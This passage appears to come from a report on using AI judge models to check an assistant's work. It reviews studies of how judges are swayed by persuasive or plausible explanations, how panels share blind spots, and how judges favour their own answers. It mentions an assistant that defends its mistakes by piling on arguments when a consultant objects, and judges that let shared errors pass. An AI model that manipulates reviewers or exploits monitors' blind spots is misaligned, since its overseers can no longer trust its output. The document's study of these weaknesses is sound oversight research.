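The raters also scored from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the assessment handled each step. The researchers measured agreement on these scores with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with several raters and with scales.

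| | Thoroughness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three students (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Agreement among the three judge models (alpha) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of each judge with the students' average | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

On thoroughness, the judges agreed with one another much more than the students did, but their scores followed the students' average only weakly. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were consistent with a pattern that models share rather than with human judgment. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes. On conciseness, the judges didn't even agree with one another, and Claude was much stricter than DeepSeek.

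The weak correlation is less damning than it looks, though, because the students' average was itself an unreliable guide. The students' scores were mostly 4s and 5s, and usually within a point of one another, so small differences in taste could change which assessment came out ahead. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one student's scores, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

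(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect judge of true quality would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23, so GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks respectable. This rough calculation suggests that the study can't show whether the judges or the students were better at recognising thorough legal reasoning. More raters, or a scale that spread the scores out, would give a clearer answer.

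A high score for reasoning also shouldn't reassure the consultant much. In the study, the students gave GPT-5.4's assessments an average of 4.27 for thoroughness when it had predicted the court's decision correctly, and 4.20 when it hadn't. Its predictions were right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the instructions, and always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%. A judge model could agree perfectly with these students about the quality of an argument and still be almost no help in deciding whether to believe its conclusion.

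More specific instructions may help judge models agree with experts. Chlapanis and colleagues, cited by Raina and colleagues, studied Greek bar exam questions and found that judge models matched human experts only when their scoring guides pointed to passages that experts had marked in the correct answers. An expert has to prepare such a guide for each question, so a lawyer with a new case wouldn't have one.

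## Can a judge model be persuaded too?

A judge model can protect a consultant from a confident but misleading note only if its verdict depends on the evidence in the note, not on how convincing the note sounds. Some judge models are swayed by wording even when the answer is plainly right or wrong. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive wording raised older judge models' scores for incorrect maths solutions by up to 8% on average.

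Recommendations at work can rarely be checked against a known correct answer, so the judge model has to weigh one argument against another. Courts do the same, which makes legal cases a good test.

### Two advocates and a judge

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide 15 real appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases on which the human judges had disagreed, because a split court suggests that competent lawyers could reach either result. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. In each trial, the judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, each from a different advocate.

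These cases have no agreed right answer, so the researchers measured how much the verdict depended on which model had written the arguments. Each advocate argued for either side at random. A judge that ignored the arguments would therefore side with each advocate about half the time. For a pair of advocates, the measure is

persuadability = |wins for advocate 1 − wins for advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

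If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the 20 judge set-ups scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would still score about 0.04, because one advocate would usually get a few more wins by luck. Luck could therefore explain part of the lowest scores, but it is unlikely to explain the highest. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won about 90% of the time with one DeepSeek judge.

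A low score can mean that a judge forms its own view of the case, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to find out which. In one, they swapped the order of the two sides, and in the other, they gave each judge a single argument against the verdict it had reached without any arguments.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Changed its verdict when the order changed | Changed its verdict after a one-sided argument |
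|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 0.11 | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano had one of the lowest persuadability scores, but changing the order changed its verdict about as often as if it were choosing at random. Most one-sided arguments also changed its verdict. It seems to have scored low only because it couldn't compare the two sides. The larger Claude, Gemini and GPT models had similarly low scores but changed their verdicts much less often in these two extra tests, which suggests that they did make their own judgements.

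The researchers attribute the changes in the third column to order, but some of them are probably random. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict on a case 92% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt would give different verdicts between 8% and 15% of the time. Its 11% rate of change falls within that range. By the same calculation, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would differ only 3% to 6% of the time, so its 18% rate suggests that order had a real effect.

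### Do judges prefer better arguments?

To test whether judges side with the better argument and not just the better-sounding one, Suttle and Lillis had the same advocate model argue against itself. One version had seen a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, and the other had seen only the facts and the legal question. The better-informed version won most of the verdicts in all eight match-ups, with between 51% and 68%. Legal content therefore made some difference, though only one of the eight results was clear on its own.

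Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. Both favoured GPT-5.1 overall, as the judge models did. But neither put GPT-4o last, while the judge models consistently ranked it least persuasive. The judge models may have been responding to style, or to legal points that the graduates missed. The graduates' choices can't settle which, because they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs (κ = 0.12).

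In the BCG conversations, GPT-4 often added more points when a consultant challenged it. In the legal study, extra points helped with some judges and hurt with others. The advocate that made more arguments won 55% to 59% of the time when the four Qwen set-ups judged, but only 43% to 45% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro did. The argument counts are rough, since a model did most of the counting. When two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 submissions, they got the same number only once.

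### A plain explanation can be enough

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tone may not be the main problem, and that a judge may not be safe even when an answer is written in dull prose. The researchers gave 14 judges an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer that the judge could check against the image. Sometimes the answer came with an explanation, which was either plain or deliberately persuasive.

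The judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and about 30% when they saw one, with almost no difference between plain and persuasive explanations. Seeing an explanation also led them to reject fewer right answers (13% instead of 23%). The explanations made them more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they could tell right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a company that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that its judge was missing more mistakes.

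The judges could answer only about half of these hard questions on their own. On easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Unlike the other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers on the hard questions when they saw an explanation, though explanations did sway Luna on a second set of images.

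A confident tone can even make a wrong answer less persuasive. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 openly available models that several other models all disagreed with their answer. The models dropped 23% of their correct general-knowledge answers when the others simply stated a wrong one, 19% when the others claimed to be certain, and 25% when the others gave a one-line reason. A judge may therefore resist a confident tone and still accept a calm, plausible but mistaken reason, such as 8% growth that came from a clearance sale.

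### Several rounds of pressure

Experiments with older models suggest that it is risky to let the answering model reply to the judge's objections. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, GPT-4o initially answered 56% of the knowledge questions correctly, but gave up about half of those correct answers within three rounds of misleading argument. The nine models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, gave up an average of 79% of their initially correct answers.

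Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried up to four rounds of persuasion on six older models, using 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. GPT-4o mini resisted on 84% of the general questions but only 43% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, resisted on 4% and 2%. These scores may overstate resistance, because they count questions that a model got wrong from the start as resisted. Larger models were not always more resistant, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted more than the version ten times larger. Asking the models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade, so a company should test that instruction before adding it to a judge's prompt.

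Some newer models are harder to persuade, at least with a single argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models one argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Qwen3.5 35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23%, compared with 97% for the older Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped the models resist. No one appears to have repeated the longer experiments with the strongest models of late 2026.

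### A judge that never changes its mind

A judge model that could never be persuaded would also be faulty. If the consultant points out that a clearance sale produced most of the growth in the women's brand, a judge that had approved the note should change its verdict. Suttle and Lillis write that a judge "must be persuadable, but not unduly so".

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* shows what happens when developers train a model only to resist persuasion. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B either on examples of resisting bad arguments or on a mixture that also included examples of accepting good ones. The table shows how the model behaved after three rounds.

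| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: valid corrections accepted | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Trained only to resist | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Trained on both | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

A model trained only to resist persuasion almost never changed its answers to safety questions, whether or not they were right. The mixed training worked well on those questions, but on knowledge questions, which are closer to a consultant's work, the model still gave up about three-quarters of its right answers.

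Instructions in the prompt involve a similar trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo tested five that were meant to stop models from following a mistaken group. The strongest helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on general-knowledge questions, but they then accepted 15.3 points fewer valid corrections. By those figures, the instruction pays off only if the model is right in more than about two-thirds of its disagreements:

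15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3) ≈ 66%

The researchers wrote one of the five instructions themselves, telling the model to decide on the merits and favour neither side. This instruction had the same drawback. They argue that a model in this position has only its own answer and the group's as evidence, so new wording can shift its preference between the two but can't help it determine which is right.

The model did better when it worked through the question first, because this gave it new evidence. In subjects such as maths and physics, where a model can derive the answer, it kept 7.2 points more of its correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more valid corrections. In subjects that depend on recall, neither figure clearly changed. A judge model could use this method to recalculate the growth of the women's brand without the sale, but it couldn't derive what an investment will earn next year.

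### Judging the claims without the rhetoric

A company could have one model reduce the note to a list of claims, then give a judge model only that list and the sources. The judge would read that Kleding should choose the women's brand because its revenue grew by 8%, but would not see the note's compliments and apologies.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea, with mixed results. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes a two-step method that removes citation formatting and polish from the answers, then compares them. In the first step, the rewriting model also recorded where support was missing or weak, so it did part of the judging. If that model drops or softens a flawed claim, the judge can't find the flaw.

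Style may not be the main cause of a judge's mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student maths solutions that a judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format. The judge still misgraded 64 of them just as badly.

The results from Cai and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation at first, as well as the rhetoric. The judge would reach a verdict from the recommendation and sources alone, then check the reasons one by one. In their experiment, an explanation helped wrong answers more when it was part of the same text as the answer than when it was separate. Similarly, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weaker judges passed more answers when they saw the answering model's reasoning.

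A rewrite of an answer for a judge model has to keep some of the original wording. For example, the claim that the women's brand "will clearly" do best is unjustified partly because of the word "clearly", so removing that word would hide the overconfidence from a judge whose criteria include certainty.

### Giving the judge something to compare with

A reference answer gives the judge a standard that the note can't change. In a test on 500 pairs of answers, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was 65% with no help, 85% with relevant background facts and 92% with the correct answer.

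That works when only one answer is acceptable. In another task, where many outputs were acceptable and the judge already had the source article, adding a reference raised the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. A judge given a reference note about Kleding might likewise reject a good note that used a different argument. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar imbalance in 624 factual answers. Judges using references wrongly accepted only 5 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Judges also often disregarded references that conflicted with what they had learned in training, according to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026).

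When no reference exists, the judge can write its own answer before it reads the note. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges got better at spotting mistakes when their own answer was right, but did worse when it was wrong because they marked down correct answers that disagreed with it. Cai and colleagues also had judges answer first, which raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%. Telling them to judge conservatively raised it by 25%, but the effect varied widely between models, and one did slightly worse.

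### Keeping the judge out of the conversation

*Challenging the Evaluator* found that models judge a dispute better when neither side is the user, and the legal study shows how much this can matter. When Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a one-sided argument in a fresh prompt, it departed from its original verdict in 11% of cases. When the same argument came as a user's reply to that verdict, it did so in 55%. The rate instead fell from 17% to 11% for GPT-5.1 and from 76% to 59% for DeepSeek-chat, perhaps because seeing their earlier verdicts anchored them.

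This comparison doesn't test a judge on an office assistant's answers, but it supports a simple precaution. The software can give the judge the consultant's objection and GPT-4's reply as a quoted document, ask for one verdict, and not let GPT-4 argue with it. If the consultant disputes the verdict, the software can start a fresh judge and include her new evidence.

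## Do several judge models make fewer mistakes than one?

A company worried that one judge will miss a flaw could ask several and follow the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that when a group decides between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote, larger groups are more likely to choose correctly, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong.

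Suppose three judges each give the right verdict on 70% of answers. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

With five such judges the figure is 84%, and with nine it is 90%. (If each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem runs the other way and a larger group does worse.)

All of this gain comes from correct judges outvoting mistaken ones, so it disappears if the judges are all wrong about the same answers. Suppose the manager who mentions the clearance sale never names the women's brand, and every judge misses the connection. All nine judges would then approve the note, and the consultant would feel much safer than she was. If judges always made their mistakes together, a panel of nine would be right 70% of the time, the same as one judge.

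### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families (lines of related models, such as GPT or Claude) judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

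For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. On MNLI the average correlation, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then converts k judges into an effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

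Survey researchers need this formula because nine people from one household tell them less than nine strangers do. For Kohli's panel it gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so any number of judges with this correlation would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes, and five judges are already worth 1.96.

Kohli also simulated a panel of judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes, to see how accurate it would be. The table includes a fourth test on RewardBench, where the judge chooses between two answers.

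| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A panel protects a company against choosing a poor judge. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it everywhere else, but Kohli needed the correct labels to identify that judge, and a company may not have such labels for its own work. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so a company that picked one at random would on average have done 4.5 points worse than the panel.

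More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. For instance, giving more weight to accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points. Dropping a judge sometimes helped more. The panel's accuracy rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely tracked those of Claude and GPT-4o.

### Were they really mistakes?

Language inference is very different from reviewing a business recommendation, and many of these items have no clear answer. On 82% of the MNLI items, more than a fifth of the hundred people did not choose the label that Kohli counted as correct. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that most people did not choose.

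That can't be the whole explanation, because on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, whose answers have fixed labels, they were equivalent to about two.

More judges don't solve the problem either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three language tasks and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item. If 60 people in 100 choose one label and 30 another, a good panel should split about the same way. By this measure, the 32 models did as well as two to four people picked at random.

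The evidence closest to business decisions comes from *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026). Judge models predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its customers to see which works better. A panel of 16 votes was equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Requiring panels from two different models to be unanimous made the predictions somewhat more reliable, but only 21% of the tests met that requirement.

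### Asking the same model again

The cheapest way to form a panel is to run one model several times. This can reduce the effect of random variation in its verdicts, but if the model misinterprets the interviews, it will probably do so each time.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested repeated votes from the same model on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to trick judges. Errors in verdicts from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to only 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Verdicts from the MiniMax models varied more, with error correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, but five votes were still equivalent to only about 1.3 independent votes.

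Yang and colleagues also tested juries that mixed models from different families. These juries did worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent, so mixing families was not enough to make the errors independent when every judge answered the same prompt.

Judges can also discuss the answer, but it is unclear whether this helps. Yang and colleagues found that a weak judge's final verdicts were up to 32 points more accurate after a debate with a stronger one. But their software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer, and they hadn't kept the logs needed to tell how often this happened. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small judge models, no group that debated did better than its strongest member. The best jury of three that voted barely beat the best single judge, scoring 89.61% against 89.55%.

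### Changing the judge

If one judge can be as good as a panel, a company might prefer to spend its money on a newer or larger one. This sometimes improves accuracy. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model was 46% accurate on LLMBar, and the next size up was 62% accurate. But on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest (77% against 78%). Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, which could be chance, and no judge came first on every dataset.

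A new judge can also make different kinds of mistakes from the one it replaces. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. But the share of a judge's errors that came from passing a wrong answer, rather than failing a right one, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A company that swaps one accurate judge for another might therefore think its assistant has improved when the new judge is only more lenient.

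The 96.5% figure can also easily miss errors that the judges share. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers treated a verdict as true if at least 90% of their judge set-ups agreed on it. If nearly all the set-ups made the same mistake, it counted as a correct verdict.

A panel of lenient and strict judges could even out their differences in leniency, but it would still miss any flaw that they all miss.

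### When the judge would have made the same mistake

Errors that judges share with one another matter only if the company uses a panel, but errors that a judge shares with the answering model matter even with one judge. If GPT-4 overlooks the clearance sale and the judge would have overlooked it too, the judge is unlikely to flag its absence from the note.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

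The researchers then used one model's answers as the marking key for the others, to simulate a judge with no other information. This judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistakes. Scores were especially inflated for some models from the judge's own developer. The judge also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

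In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judge models marked free-text answers without a key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

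The obvious remedy is a judge from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may achieve less than it promises. Say that one model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims, another wrongly accepts p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

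The part before the plus sign is what they would both accept by chance, and the rest comes from their shared errors. In this invented example, the answering model accepts 30% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations, which were 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them.

| Judge | False claims the judge accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
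| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 7.9% |
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 6.0% |

Switching to a judge from another model family reduces shared error by less than two points here, while halving the judge's own error rate reduces it by almost five. A less accurate judge from another family could easily leave the company worse off.

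Measurements on 15 openly available models also showed little benefit from pairing models from different families. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim in 9.8% of cases, against 8.9% for two from different families. A second method of measurement reversed the order, with 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. These figures come from classifiers that Gorbett and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity. When they used the models' written verdicts instead, the overall rate was higher, at 13.3%.

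A judge that works differently from a language model can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on the same material with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

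Most of those errors concerned work that the human raters had also disagreed about, so some may not be plain mistakes. The errors still limit what a company can gain by letting a cheap judge settle the easy cases and passing the rest to an expensive one. Using Jev as the cheap judge often saved money, but when the remaining cases went to these three models, the arrangement never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

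### Do judges prefer their own writing?

A judge might also favour its own answers. This bias is hard to measure, since a good model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. All eight models did this, including those whose answers were among the weakest.

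Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect slightly, so it doesn't seem to depend on a judge seeing its own name. Part of it may come from how a model rates the options being discussed, rather than from favouritism in the usual sense. A model that rates a certain drug as the best first choice will recommend it, and will then give high rankings to answers that do the same. Asking a model to judge its own note about Kleding has the same weakness, because whatever led it to choose the women's brand is still present when it marks the note.

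Judges may also favour text because its wording is familiar. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older families of open models. No judge assessed its own text, but judges did assess text from other models in their family. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other judges. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict word by word, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

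*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that written criteria don't fully prevent self-preference, which grew with answer length on two of the paper's tests. Self-preference isn't universal, however. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no family preference among judges of answers from three models.

A company can avoid the most direct kind of self-preference by having a different model check the work, as Microsoft does when Claude reviews a GPT draft, but this doesn't make the reviewer independent. In Kohli's study, the errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.59, higher than the 0.44 between the two OpenAI models on the panel. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, but these may still miss the same errors when used as reviewers.

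### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularised the idea of replacing one large judge model with several small ones. Its panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three fairly cheap models from different companies. The panel cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 and agreed better with human markers on three sets of factual questions, where the judges had a reference answer. On one set, its kappa with the human markers was 0.76, against 0.63 for GPT-4.

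Most of that advantage came from GPT-4 being a weak judge for this task with the standard prompt, not from voting. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.73. On the same set, Haiku alone scored 0.75 and each of the other two small models scored 0.73. On another set, Haiku beat the panel it belonged to.

The panel's more useful advantage was that its errors varied least from one answering model to another. Verga and colleagues compared each judge's scores for different models with human markers' scores, and found that some judges were generous to certain models, often to themselves. A company choosing between assistants from several makers therefore has a good reason to use a mixed panel, since no maker's judge decides the result alone.

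Diversity can raise accuracy too, when the models make different mistakes. In *FORUM* (2026), models had to locate the object in a picture that matched a description. Three models from different families, with an error correlation of 0.47, averaged 49.2 alone and scored 54.6 together. Three Qwen models, with a correlation of 0.62, rose only from 50.0 to 52.5. The gain was larger where the correlation was lower, though finding an object in a picture is very different from criticising a report. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) adds that pooling helps most when the models have complementary strengths and are about equally accurate. A weak model may contribute different opinions, but too many of them will be wrong.

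Choosing the most accurate models one by one isn't necessarily the best way to build a panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and searched for better panels by swapping out one or two members. The best swaps they found raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. A version of the search that put more weight on diversity replaced good but redundant models, ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Some of the gain may be luck, because the search picked the best of thousands of possible panels.

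Disagreement within a panel also helps identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on MNLI, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when at least one dissented. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which had judges assess how AI agents handle risk, unanimous verdicts from five judges matched the reference label in 97.7% of cases. When only a majority agreed, the best judge matched it in 61%.

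A company could use disagreement between judges to decide which answers people should check, but this may save only a modest amount of work. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and people would have to review all of those to reach about 251 of the panel's 280 errors (90%). The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors, whereas independent judges would have made almost no unanimous errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every judge shares and why disagreement doesn't reveal it. Finding such a mistake requires a check from outside the panel.

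### Making the mistakes less alike

Rewording the instructions is the easiest thing to try, but it does little to make the judges' errors less similar. Kohli tried new wording for all nine judges, reversed the order of the labels and added some randomness, and the panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes. Step-by-step reasoning lowered that number to 1.94. When Li and colleagues reordered the options for one judge at a time, that judge's errors became more similar to the others' in 37 of 91 comparisons.

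In these experiments, every judge read the same material and did the same job. A company can instead give its judges different evidence. One judge could read only the interviews and list every remark that bears on the women's brand's growth. Another could get only the spreadsheet, with a tool for running calculations, and look for anything odd in the monthly figures. The clearance sale appears in both places, as a manager's remark and as a €3 million bump in revenue, so if the first judge failed to understand the remark, the second could still find the bump. These studies didn't test this arrangement. Neither judge could notice a contradiction between the interviews and the spreadsheet, so someone would have to compare their findings.

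Human reviewers also make different mistakes. From the hundred labels on each item, Kohli estimated that ten people are worth about four to six independent votes, roughly twice as many as nine models. The estimate for people is probably too high, because they came from the same crowd whose majority defined the correct answer. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better.

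Under Gorbett and colleagues' formula, adding an employee to a judge model could catch more flaws than adding a second model, even if the employee is the weaker checker. Suppose two models each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. Together they miss about 10%. An employee might miss 26%, as people reading the full article did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. If she replaces the second model and her misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first model's, together they miss about 7%.

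That benefit depends on her reading the note before she sees the judge's verdict. If she sees the verdict first and tends to follow it, she will tend to miss the same flaws as the judge. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both would overlook about 14% of flaws, which is worse than having the second judge model.

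## How can an organisation test a judge model before relying on it?

A judge model's scores on public tests don't show how well it will do on a particular company's work. To find out, the company can have experts label a sample of its own assistant's answers, run the judge on the same answers and compare the results. Suppose the consultants' employer does this with 1,000 answers, and the experts find that 50 are flawed.

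### Choosing and labelling the answers

The company should draw the sample at random from production output of the kind the judge will check. If the concern is an assistant that defends its mistakes, the sample needs to include conversations in which users objected, sometimes to correct answers. Otherwise the test won't show whether the judge can tell an honest defence from persuasion bombing.

Testing a judge on 50 flawed and 50 sound answers is quicker than reading 1,000 random answers to find 50 flawed ones, but it makes the judge's warnings look far too reliable. A judge that catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would raise 45 warnings on the smaller test, 40 of them correct (89%). On the random sample, only 30% of its warnings would be correct, because sound answers are so much more common.

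The experts should label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), two annotators at first questioned the labels a language model suggested, but grew more comfortable with them over time. If the experts saw the verdicts, they might accept 20 of the judge's 95 false alarms as real flaws and overlook 5 of the 10 flaws it missed. The judge would then seem to catch 92% of flawed answers instead of 80%, although it hadn't improved.

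Experts also make mistakes, which matter more when flaws are rare. If they wrongly call just 2% of the 950 sound answers flawed, they add 19 sound answers to the 50 flawed ones. The judge would rightly pass most of those 19, but those passes would count as misses, and its measured catch rate would fall from 80% to about 61%. A second expert should therefore check every answer that the first one calls flawed, and some of the others.

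### What the judge's warnings are worth

The judge flags 135 of the 1,000 answers. Comparing its verdicts with the experts' labels gives this table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The judge's sensitivity (the share of flawed answers it flags) is 40/50, or 80%, and its specificity (the share of sound answers it leaves unflagged) is 855/950, or 90%. The sensitivity estimate is less certain because it is based on only 50 answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, compared with 88% to 92% for specificity.

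If a reviewer needs 10 minutes per answer, reading the flagged ones takes 22.5 hours, while reading all 1,000 would take about 167. The reviewer finds a flawed answer every 34 minutes on average, instead of every 200. But about 70% of the warnings are false alarms, and there is roughly a one in six chance that the next five will all be false. A reviewer who has just dismissed five in a row may not read the sixth carefully. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article recognised only about three-quarters of the flaws. If reviewers do the same, they will find 30 of the 40 flawed answers that were flagged, and 20 of the original 50 will get through.

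The next table shows what other judges would do with the same 1,000 answers.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers flagged | Warnings that are correct | Flaws missed | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 135 | 30% | 10 | 22.5 hours |
| 90% | 90% | 140 | 32% | 5 | 23 hours |
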